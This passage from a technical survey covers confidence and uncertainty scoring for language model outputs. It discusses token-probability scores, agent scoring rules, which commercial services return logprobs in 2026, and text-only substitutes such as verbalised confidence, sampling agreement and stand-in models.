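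The simplest version of the score multiplies the probabilities of the selected tokens and the answer tokens. The full version also adds the probabilities of close variants, each made by replacing one selected token with another that had a probability above 0.01. On average, it sums the probabilities of about seven sequences, including the original.

In the table above, the attention chain has a much lower ECE than the whole-response probability, but it ranks responses worse on both mathematics sets. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the lower ECE came from the probabilities of the selected tokens. They kept UQAC's selected tokens but replaced each one's probability with a constant, the average token probability over all of that model's responses on that dataset. The score then depends only on how many tokens the method selects. With a constant of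 0.93, five tokens give a score of 0.70 and ten give 0.48. For the Qwen2.5 models they tested, the constant-based score usually had a lower ECE than the original.

So the probabilities of these tokens seem to contribute little to calibration, and the number of tokens may matter more. Part of the improvement may be an artefact of the balanced test sets, though, because multiplying several numbers just below 1 moves overconfident scores towards 0.5, which is exactly the average accuracy on a balanced set.

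### Counting the tokens on which two models disagree

Li, Liu and colleagues then looked for a more informative count. They run a second, smaller model over the finished response, and compare the two models' distributions over the next token at every position in the trace. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P + Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

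H is the entropy. Measured in bits, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. Suppose one model gives "6" a probability of 0.9 and "7" a probability of 0.1, while the other gives "6" 0.1 and "7" 0.9. The average of the two distributions gives each token 0.5 and has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the divergence is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The threshold for Qwen2.5 models is 0.50, so this token counts as divergent. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the divergence would be 0.28 and the token wouldn't count.

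If m is the number of divergent tokens, the confidence is

$$C(m) = \max(0.95 - 0.09\,m,\; 0.05)$$

A response with no divergent tokens scores 0.95, one with five scores 0.50, and one with ten or more scores 0.05. A second version raises the response's average token probability to the power m + 4. The table shows averages over eight models and four sets of mathematics problems.

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
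|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 0.393 | 0.738 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.350 | 0.735 |
| Attention chain, plain product | 0.308 | 0.616 |
| Count of divergent tokens | 0.130 | 0.753 |
| Count combined with average token probability | 0.132 | 0.808 |

The improvement in ECE is large, but these test sets were also balanced between right and wrong answers, which favours a formula that spreads scores evenly around 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, the length-normalised score had an ECE of 0.436, which implies an average score of about 0.94. The model's real accuracy on MATH-500 was 76%, so the gap between average score and accuracy in ordinary use would be about 0.18. On AIME25 contest problems, where its accuracy was 9%, the gap would be over 0.8.

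On average, the count alone ranks responses only slightly better than the length-normalised probability, but the result depends on difficulty. The count had the higher AUROC in 15 of 16 comparisons on the two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, while the length-normalised probability had the higher AUROC in 15 of 16 on the two harder sets, AIME24 and AIME25. One likely reason is that long attempts at hard problems often reach the floor at ten tokens and then all get the same score.

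Longer traces have more room for disagreement, so the number of divergent tokens could simply reflect length. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this by dividing that number by the total number of tokens in the trace. Accuracy still fell from at least 97% in the tenth of responses with the lowest ratio to about 50% in the tenth with the highest. It fell further with the raw count, to below 30% at eleven or more divergent tokens, so length probably accounts for part of the signal.

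The text-only version replaces the original model with a second outside model. The method runs Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on the response and counts the tokens on which they disagree. It needs no probabilities from the model that wrote the response, but it does need the text of the trace, which some services hide. On four sets of contest problems, the average ECE was between 0.115 and 0.127 for three models, including DeepSeek-V3.2.

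The count was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence but worse at ranking responses. When the model stated its confidence along with its answer, the stated figures had an average AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.40, while the count on the same responses had an AUROC of 0.67 and an ECE of 0.14. Raising the stated confidence to the power m + 4 kept the AUROC at 0.84 and reduced the ECE to 0.07. But asking for a confidence figure lowered DeepSeek's average accuracy from 57.5% to 51.5% or less.

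### Agents that act over many turns

An agent works through a task in turns. In each one it takes an action, such as calling a tool or writing to the user, and then receives a result. Bouchard and Chauhan score only the tokens of the action, leaving out any reasoning before it, and combine the scores of the turns into one. If sᵢ is the score of turn i and there are T turns, the four main rules are

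$$s_1, \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} s_i, \qquad \min_i s_i, \qquad s_T$$

If three turns score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the overall score is 0.9 under the first-turn rule, 0.7 under the mean, 0.4 under the minimum and 0.8 under the last-turn rule. Multiplying the three scores would give 0.29, and the product would keep shrinking as turns were added.

The experiments covered five models on BFCL-v4, a benchmark of tasks that require several function calls, and on simulated customer service for an airline, a telecom company and a shop. A task counted as a success if it passed the benchmark's automatic checks, such as whether the database ended in the right state. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the five models, where each turn's score is the joint probability of the action's tokens. The last row uses only the number of turns to rank tasks, with fewer turns taken as a sign of success.

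| Rule | BFCL-v4 | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Mean | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Minimum | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Last turn | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Number of turns | not reported | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

On customer service tasks, no rule was much better than chance on average, and counting turns worked better than all of them. Results also varied widely between rules and between datasets. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the mean had an AUROC of 0.73 and the first turn 0.23. With length-normalised scores, the minimum reached 0.72 for GPT-4o mini on retail tasks but only 0.24 on telecom. Across three ways of scoring a turn, the four rules, five models and four datasets, 91 of 240 AUROCs were below 0.5. Most of these could be noise, since the airline set has only 50 tasks and the others 114 to 200, but in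 21 cases the whole 95% confidence interval was below 0.5.

More elaborate rules did no better. Bouchard and Chauhan adapted a published method that gives more weight to turns where the agent seems to drift from the task, and the best variant of this method had an average AUROC of 0.43 on customer service. Even picking the best token-probability score for each model and dataset after seeing the results gave an average of only 0.63. Picking in the same way gave 0.69 for scores that ask the model to judge its own work and 0.71 for scores that compare its actions with those in three repeated runs.

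A score can mean different things in different turns. A question to the customer has many good wordings, so its joint probability may be low even when asking is the right step. A tool call has a fixed format, so its tokens can be probable even if the agent has chosen the wrong tool. Any rule that combines scores across turns mixes these cases, so a developer would have to test it on their model and task before relying on it.

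## What access the score needs, and what services return

To compute the joint probability of a response, a user needs the probability of each token the model wrote, including the end token. The user doesn't need the model's weights or the probabilities of tokens the model could have written instead.

Someone who has the weights can run the model over the response and read off each token's log probability (logprob). Some commercial services also return a logprob with each token. For "Canberra", a complete set would be −0.69 for "Can", −0.01 for "berra" and −0.11 for the end token, which add up to −0.81.

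Services may leave out the end token's logprob. OpenAI describes its logprobs as covering each output token in the content of the message. xAI's *Chat Completions*, a reference page from the developer of the Grok models, has the same wording. The end token is not part of the visible content, so its logprob is probably missing. The product for "Canberra" would then be 0.495 instead of 0.446.

### Five levels of access

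The table orders the levels from most to least access. Each level also permits the scores in the rows below it.

| Access | What the user gets | Scores it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything the model computes | Probability of any text, including text the model did not write; scores based on attention or internal states |
| Full distributions | The probability of every token in the vocabulary, at each step of the response | Exact entropy at each token; divergence from a second model with the same vocabulary |
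| Top few logprobs | The logprobs of the chosen token and of the most probable alternatives | Approximate entropy at each token; comparison of one-token labels |
| Chosen-token logprobs | One number per token | Joint probability, length-normalised probability, perplexity, minimum token probability, MARS; with repeated sampling, semantic entropy |
| Text only | The response | Sampling agreement, verbalised confidence, response length |

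The joint probability needs only the fourth level of access. Contextualized Sequence Likelihood needs the first level because it uses the model's attention. BaseCal also needs the first level because it runs the base model over the response.

With logprob access, a user can score the model's response but usually no other text, because the service returns logprobs only for output tokens. A user who receives "Canberra" and wants to know the probability of "Sydney" can find it only if "Sydney" is a single token and appears among the alternatives at the first position. Otherwise the list gives only an upper limit, since a missing token cannot be more probable than the least probable one listed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), which studies logprobs as a way to detect when a service has changed a model, uses this limit to fill gaps in its data.

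A short list of alternatives also leaves the entropy uncertain. Suppose a service returns the five most probable tokens at some position, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.12, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03. The remaining 0.03 could all belong to a sixth token, which would make the entropy 1.05. If it were spread equally over all the other tokens in a vocabulary of 201,088, the entropy would be 1.42.

### Two meanings of "black-box"

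Researchers label these levels "white-box" and "black-box", but they define the terms differently. *LM-Polygraph* and CVS Health's software library classify scores based on token probabilities as white-box, even if a commercial service supplies the probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues call their method "black-box" although it depends on logprobs, presumably because it does not use the weights.

Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, also distinguish versions of their method by access to the model's internals. The method produces a set of answers to a multiple-choice question that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. The main version needs the model's hidden states, which are its internal numerical representation of the question. They call the version for commercial services a "blackbox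 API extension". The name implies that this version works without hidden states, but doesn't make clear whether it needs logprobs.

Developers can't use a method that is "black-box" in Chauvin and colleagues' sense with a service that returns only text. The terms "logprob access" and "text-only access" avoid the ambiguity of "black-box".

### What services return in late 2026

Most of the newest closed models no longer return logprobs, while hosts of open-weight models often do.

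OpenAI makes access to logprobs depend on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how many tokens the model uses to reason before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept requests for logprobs only when the effort is "none", the default for both. Any other setting produces an error. The original GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions reject requests for logprobs at every setting.

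The GPT-6 family follows the same rule, but some of its models cannot turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support logprobs. In late November, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* told developers to remove logprobs from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting, but GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra have it, which implies that these three can return logprobs when they don't reason. A program that relied on logprobs from GPT-6 Sol, released on 22 September, would therefore have lost them by upgrading to GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later.

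Google has withdrawn logprobs from its newer models. J_Kvt reported on the company's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned none, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A staff member replied in August 2026 that this was "WAI" (working as intended) for all 3.X models.

Anthropic does not return logprobs for its Claude models. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* guide, for developers who want to use Claude through software written for OpenAI's models, lists the logprob settings as "ignored" and the corresponding response field as "always empty". The guide refers developers to Claude's native interface for several other missing features but not for logprobs, which suggests that the native interface doesn't return them either.

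xAI changed its policy between 2025 and 2026. When Chauvin and colleagues surveyed services in 2025, all available xAI models returned logprobs. By October 2026, xAI no longer supported them for Grok 4.20 and newer models. Older models can still return up to eight alternatives per token.

DeepSeek, by contrast, seems to have expanded access to logprobs. According to Apidog's *DeepSeek API*, a third-party copy of the company's 2025 documentation, requesting logprobs from its reasoning model caused an error. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, which covers the V4 models of 2026, lists four settings that don't work while the model reasons, and logprobs are not among them. *Plain text conversation*, a reference page from the reseller EvoLink, describes V4 requests for up to 20 alternatives per token. This suggests that V4 returns logprobs, but developers would need to test it in the mode they intend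 to use.

| Provider | Models | Logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No; the request causes an error |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Only with reasoning off |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Apparently, only with reasoning off |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to a user |
| Google | Gemini 3.X | No |
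| Anthropic | Claude models | No; the setting has no effect |
| xAI | Models before Grok 4.20 | Yes |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 and newer | No; the setting has no effect |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Apparently yes |

Open-weight models are the main alternative. Anyone with the hardware can download them and run them with full access, or they can be used through a company that hosts them. One host, DeepInfra, returns the logprob of every generated token, with up to 20 alternatives for each, and mentions confidence scoring as a use.

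Many hosts don't return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues tested OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers and 500 models. They sent the one-letter prompt "x" to all 813 endpoints (each is one model at one provider) and got a response from 710. When they repeated the request and asked for logprobs, 164 of the 710 (23%) returned them, including open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. Fireworks AI and Azure returned 5 logprobs per token, xAI returned 8, and the other providers returned 20.

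The survey counted endpoints, so it doesn't show what share of requests could return logprobs. It is also out of date in at least one respect, because xAI has since dropped logprobs from its newer models.

Access to logprobs can also depend on the interface used to reach a model. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin found that Gemini rejected the logprob setting through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface, and a reply confirmed that this interface did not yet support it. Chauvin and colleagues noticed that from 24 September 2025, requests for logprobs from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter had to allow at least 16 output tokens. OpenAI's own interface still accepted requests for a single token, which is enough for a one-token label.

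### Why providers withhold logprobs

None of these providers explains its restriction in the announcement or documentation. In its reply, Google confirms that the change is deliberate but gives no reason. On OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that logprobs "are not supported with reasoning models". The message doesn't explain why.

Many people infer that providers want to make their models harder to copy. A competitor can train a new model on an existing model's outputs, and logprobs would make each output more informative by also showing how probable the alternatives were. Researchers have also shown that logprobs can leak proprietary information about a model. Hosts' behaviour fits this explanation, since a company that serves public weights has no such secrets to protect.

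The explanation doesn't fit every detail. OpenAI apparently still allows logprobs on three GPT-6 models when reasoning is off, so it can't be trying to withhold them from everyone. When reasoning is on, it also disables temperature and a related sampling control, which suggests that the limit on logprobs may be part of a broader restriction on reasoning models. The reason could be technical, commercial or both.

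Chauvin and colleagues hope that users will demand logprobs, especially for open-weight models, because logprobs let outsiders check whether a service still runs the same model. Some providers might prefer to avoid such checks, but there is no direct evidence that this has influenced their policies.

### When the returned logprobs mislead

If a program treats missing logprobs as an empty list, it can give every response a joint probability of 1, which means complete certainty. This can happen when a service ignores the logprobs setting, as Anthropic and xAI do, because the request succeeds but the list of logprobs is empty or absent. The sum of an empty list is 0, and the exponential of 0 is 1. The program should check that the number of logprobs matches the number of tokens.

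Logprobs for the message content don't cover hidden reasoning. In an example response from xAI's reference page, the model uses 94 reasoning tokens to work out 101 × 3, then nine tokens to state that the result is 303. Multiplying the probabilities of those nine tokens would give only the conditional answer probability, which can be close to 1 even if the reasoning contains a mistake. A service that shows the text of the reasoning may still not return logprobs for it.

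The meaning of logprobs can also depend on temperature. Chauvin and colleagues define them as log probabilities at temperature 1, whatever temperature the service samples at. If a service instead reported probabilities after applying the temperature, it would give "Can" 0.60 at temperature 0.5, although the model's own probability is 0.50. Under greedy decoding, it would report a probability of 1 for every generated token.

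A user with the full distribution could undo this by raising each probability to the power T and rescaling to sum to 1. For the three tokens in the example, this turns 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 back into 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, apart from rounding. This method doesn't work with only the chosen token's logprob, because the rescaling depends on all the others. But a user can still detect the problem by sending one prompt at two temperatures and comparing the logprobs of the same first token. They should be about equal if the service reports the probabilities at temperature 1.

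Some services don't let users choose the temperature. In DeepSeek's thinking mode, for example, the setting has no effect, so users can't request the greedy response. The returned response is then a random sample, and its joint probability may be low only because its wording happens to be unusual.

Services may also omit logprobs when a developer uses structured output, which forces a response into a fixed format. Developers often use it for classification, where a confidence score is especially useful. In a user's test on OpenAI's forum (*GPT-5.1/5.2*), GPT-5.1 returned nine logprobs without a required format and none with one. GPT-5.2 behaved the same way, while GPT-4.1 returned logprobs in both cases.

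Even when a service returns logprobs for structured output, their meaning depends on whether it calculates them before or after excluding the tokens that the format forbids. Suppose a format allows only city names, so the model cannot begin its answer with "The". If "Can" has a probability of 0.50 and the only other permitted token has 0.10, excluding the forbidden tokens and rescaling raises "Can" to 0.83. A service could report either 0.50 or 0.83. The higher number is the token's probability given the format, so it isn't comparable with scores from free text.

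Documentation doesn't always match what a service does. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user got a server error whenever they requested logprobs from GPT-5.2. A second user couldn't reproduce the error but found that requests for two or more alternatives per token failed on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. The logprob of the chosen token was still available, so this fault would have prevented users from estimating entropy but not from computing the joint probability. A later test in the same discussion returned 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini.

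### Identical calls, different values

A service can return different logprobs for the same token after the same prompt. Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks in August 2025, and each token's logprob fluctuated around an average. One cause is that a server processes many requests together, and the other requests in the group can slightly affect the arithmetic. Another is that successive requests may run on different hardware.

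Small errors add up over a long response. Suppose each logprob varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02 (an invented figure). The sum for the nine-token sentence about Canberra then has a standard deviation of 0.06, which changes the joint probability by about 6%. For 1,000 tokens the standard deviation is 0.63, a factor of 1.9. The length-normalised probability is much more stable, because averaging cancels most of the independent errors. The variation can also change the response itself, because a tiny shift can reverse the order of two almost equally probable tokens, and greedy decoding will then continue differently.

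Averaging over repeated calls helps with the first token, whose distribution depends only on the prompt. Chauvin and colleagues averaged each token's logprob over ten calls in their tests. Averaging is harder for later tokens because a repeated call may produce a different response, and few users can get a service to score the original response again.

A larger risk is that the provider changes the model or the way it runs. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. They compared the average logprobs in adjacent windows of 24 responses and counted a change only when the average difference exceeded 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability, and was far outside the endpoint's usual variation.

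The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers could not confirm most of the changes. When they asked companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. The strict threshold probably also missed smaller changes.

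Such a change could invalidate a confidence threshold or a fitted calibration curve without notice to the user. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that monitoring GPT-4.1 for changes with hourly one-token requests would cost $0.14 a year. In experiments with open models, the same approach could detect a single step of further training. A developer who relies on logprobs could run this check and recalibrate the score when it detects a change.

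### Why sampling does not recover the number

The joint probability is how often a model writes a given string in response to a prompt. A user with text-only access could in principle estimate it by sending the prompt many times at temperature 1 and counting how often the exact response returns. This is practical only for very short responses.

If the response has probability p, the chance that it never appears in N samples is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, so

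$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation holds when p is small. Seeing the string once is not enough for a usable estimate, though. The estimate is the number of matches divided by N, and its standard error as a share of p is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

Setting this to 10% gives N = 100(1 − p)/p, or about 100/p when p is small. The table shows the results of both formulas for responses from earlier examples.

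| Response | Joint probability | Samples to see it once, with 95% chance | Samples for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.446 | 6 | 124 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | 0.278 | 10 | 260 |
| 1,000 tokens with probability 0.99 each | 0.00004 | 75,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1,000 tokens with probability 0.9 each | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁴⁶ | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

In the third row, 2.5 million responses of 1,000 tokens each total 2.5 billion tokens. At OpenAI's standard price of $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, scoring this one response would cost $25,000, excluding any reasoning tokens. With logprob access, the same score would come with the original response.

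A small sample can't show even roughly how low the probability is. If ten samples contain no match, the 95% upper limit on p is 0.26, so the true value could be 0.2 or 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. In either case, ten samples would most likely contain few or no matches.

Users could generate far fewer than 2.5 billion tokens by estimating each token's probability separately, if the service lets them supply the beginning of a response for the model to continue. At each position, they would request the next token many times and measure how often it matches the one in the response, then multiply these frequencies across positions. For 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, a 10% relative error requires about 1,010 samples per position, or roughly a million one-token requests to score one response. Each request would also have to process the prompt and the text so far.

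The frequency of a response among samples may also converge to a number other than its joint probability. Many services use a setting called top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total. Anthropic fixes this total at 0.99 for Claude 4.7 and later models. Dropping the least probable tokens can raise the probability of each remaining token by a factor of up to 1/0.99. The frequency of a 100-token response could therefore be up to 2.7 times its joint probability, and that of a 1,000-token response up to about 23,000 times. A response that contains one of the excluded tokens would never appear.

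These requirements apply to the probability of an exact string. Responses that name Canberra have a total probability of at least 0.724, so estimating that total with a 10% relative error takes at most 38 samples. Text-only sampling methods therefore count answers instead of strings.

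## Substitutes that need only the text

A user with text-only access cannot compute the joint probability a model assigns to its response, and estimating it by sampling is practical only for very short responses. The usual substitutes do not estimate this probability. A user can ask the model how confident it is, compare several responses to the same prompt, take probabilities from a second model, or train a separate model to predict whether a response is correct.

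The table summarises these substitutes. The target model is the one whose response the user wants to score. The third column counts calls to the target model, excluding the call that produced the response.

| Substitute | What the number estimates | Extra calls per response | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | How likely the answer is to be right, as the model puts it in words or figures | 0 or 1 | Round, high figures even when accuracy is lower |
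| Sampling agreement | Probability of the answer's meaning | About 10 | Errors that the model repeats |
| Semantic entropy from counts | Spread of the model's responses over meanings | About 10 | Repeated errors; estimates that are too low |
| SelfCheckGPT | How often other samples support each sentence | 10 to 20 | Repeated errors; true details that other samples omit |
| Stand-in model | The stand-in's own uncertainty | 0, after any training | Errors specific to the target model |
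| External calibrator | Chance that a response like this one is correct | 0, after training | Plausible wrong answers; unfamiliar subjects |

### Asking the model for a figure

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a confidence figure together, which requires no extra call. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tests this prompt and four variations. One asks for step-by-step reasoning before both. Another shows the model its answer in a new chat and asks how likely it is to be correct, which takes a second call. A third asks for several guesses with a probability for each. The last asks for a confidence figure for each reasoning step and multiplies them to get an overall confidence, so five steps at 0.95 give 0.77. Like the joint probability, this product shrinks with every step, even if all the steps are equally sound.

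Other prompts ask the model to express its confidence in words. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model sees its earlier answer and chooses one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes several methods that don't ask for a rating and instead convert phrases such as "I am not very sure" into numbers, using human ratings, labelled examples or a second model.

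Xiong and colleagues found that most stated confidence figures lay between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. Newer models show the same pattern. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models to give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions.

| Model | Most common figure | Share of responses | Different figures used |
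|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 15 |

Gemini was right on 79% of the questions where it stated a confidence of 100, and GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of those where it stated 95. Stated confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88. But 68% of Gemini's responses share its highest stated confidence, so a user can't use these scores to select only the most certain half.

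A finer scale doesn't solve this. In Dai and Wang's tests, every model's scores separated right from wrong answers slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. The preference for round numbers also persisted on unusual scales such as 0 to 73, where 90% confidence is about 66.

A stated confidence figure may not match the model's probabilities because it is itself generated text. After the word "Confidence", the model computes a distribution over the next token without necessarily looking up the token probabilities of its answer. Suppose it gives "95" a probability of 0.60, "80" 0.25 and "50" 0.15. Greedy decoding always writes 95, although the probability-weighted average of the three figures is 84.5. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) calculates such averages from the probabilities of the digits.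 The stated figures took at most 12 different values on any dataset, while the averages took at least 630. However, calculating the averages requires logprobs, and a user who has them can also compute the joint probability.

The format of the question also affects how much certainty a model expresses. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on scenarios in which it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could decline to answer, and in 80% when it gave a number. These rates should not differ this much if all three formats reflected the same internal probability.

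A model's stated confidence appears to depend partly on information the model has stored by the end of its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) replaced the model's internal state at the line break after the answer with an average state, and this disrupted the stated confidence that followed. The stored information may overlap with the answer's probability, but a user who sees only the text cannot tell how much.

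### Counting answers instead of strings

Sampling agreement compares an answer with further responses to the same prompt. Xiong and colleagues write it as

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_i = \tilde{y}\}$$

where ỹ is the original answer, the ŷᵢ are the answers in M further responses, and the term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If matching ignores wording and the samples come from temperature 1, C estimates the total probability of the answer over all its wordings.

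This total takes fewer samples to estimate than the smaller probability of a single wording. If it is 0.724 for Canberra, the standard error with ten samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.724 \times 0.276}{10}} = 0.14$$

A result of 0.6 or 0.9 would therefore be unremarkable. Taking a hundred samples reduces the error to 0.045. The method also works for a 1,000-token response whose exact wording would never recur, as long as one can extract and compare the final answers.

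Two common shortcuts raise the result. One is to sample at a lower temperature. If a single token decided between Canberra and any other city, with probabilities of 0.724 and 0.276, a temperature of 0.5 would raise Canberra's probability to 0.87. The other is to use the share of the most common answer among the samples as the score. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, the larger share in ten samples is 0.62 on average.

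Xiong and colleagues also varied the prompt between samples by rewording the question or adding a misleading hint such as "I think the answer might be ...". Agreement across such prompts measures how stable an answer is when the prompt changes, rather than its probability given a single prompt.

The count-based version of semantic entropy uses the same formula, but with each group's share of the samples as its probability. If ten samples name Canberra seven times and Sydney three times, the entropy is 0.61. If they name Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once, it is 0.80, although agreement with "Canberra" is 0.7 in both cases. Grouping ten responses takes up to 90 comparisons, two for each pair, but a small model can do these on the user's own computer.

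*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that this count-based entropy is usually too low. For example, two meanings with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33, but ten samples have a 35% chance of all expressing the first meaning, which gives an entropy of zero. Ten samples also can't give an entropy above 2.30, the value when all ten differ in meaning, however many meanings the model might express. The proposed correction estimates how many meanings exist, including those missing from the sample. This estimate alone detected wrong answers better than many more complex scores.

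SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, adapts the idea to long responses that mix true and false statements. It checks every sentence of the original response against each further sample, for instance by asking a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. A sentence that few samples support is suspect. Comparing a 20-sentence biography with ten samples would take 200 checks. The result approximates how often the model would repeat a claim in any wording. A true but minor detail can look doubtful because most samples omit it.

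### Errors that every sample repeats

All these sampling methods treat consistency as a sign of correctness, so they fail when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected such cases from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy response and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning. They then measured how well several scores separated correct answers from these errors and, separately, from all other errors.

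For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.46 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.88 on other errors. Across four models and both datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and from 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors.

Much of this gap follows from the definition. An error that was identical in 15 samples will almost always be identical in the ten used to compute the entropy, so its entropy is close to zero. Correct answers can only match that entropy or exceed it, which keeps the AUROC near or below 0.5. The results for the other scores are more informative because the selection did not use those scores directly. For the same model and dataset, the AUROC of the average logprob fell from 0.82 to 0.63, so token probabilities were also much worse at detecting these errors, though still better than chance.

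The frequency of these errors matters more than the exact AUROC. Tan and colleagues compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this trend continues, errors that sampling cannot detect will make up a growing share of all errors.

A model is more likely to repeat the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions, because there are few wrong options. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, Althoubi found that two wrong answers by Qwen3-8B to the same question matched 77% of the time with reasoning on and 65% with it off. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Althoubi also cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples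 agreed. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options, since shuffling them lowered the majority answer's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.29. Students on a graduate course ran those experiments without logging the exact model versions, so the figures are approximate.

Models often differ in the errors they repeat. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is a reason to add a second model, although doing so can't help with errors the two models share.

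### Borrowing probabilities from a stand-in

A stand-in is a model with readable token probabilities that is used in place of the closed target model. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) used one without any training. GPT-4 answered a multiple-choice question, and the confidence score for that answer was the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to its own answer to the same question.

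This score would be the same if GPT-4 had chosen another option, so it can only measure how hard the question is. Shrivastava and colleagues also attribute its success to question difficulty, since a stand-in tended to work better when it got the same questions right as the target. The correlation with GPT-4 was 0.39 for Llama 2 70B and 0.19 for the 13B version.

On its own, Llama 2's probability had an average AUROC of 0.66 for GPT-4's answers, about the same as GPT-4's stated confidence. It was more useful for breaking ties between the stated confidences, which were 0.9 on half of the questions. Adding 0.1% of Llama 2's probability to them raised the AUROC to 0.69.

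A more recent method trains the stand-in to imitate the target and makes it score the target's actual response. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, proceed as follows:

1. They send the target about 100 prompts several times each and keep the ten responses per prompt that agree best in meaning.
2. They train a small Llama 3 model to predict the tokens of these responses, using log loss.
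3. At the same time, they train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the stand-in's responses from the target's. The stand-in also learns to write responses that the discriminator mistakes for the target's.
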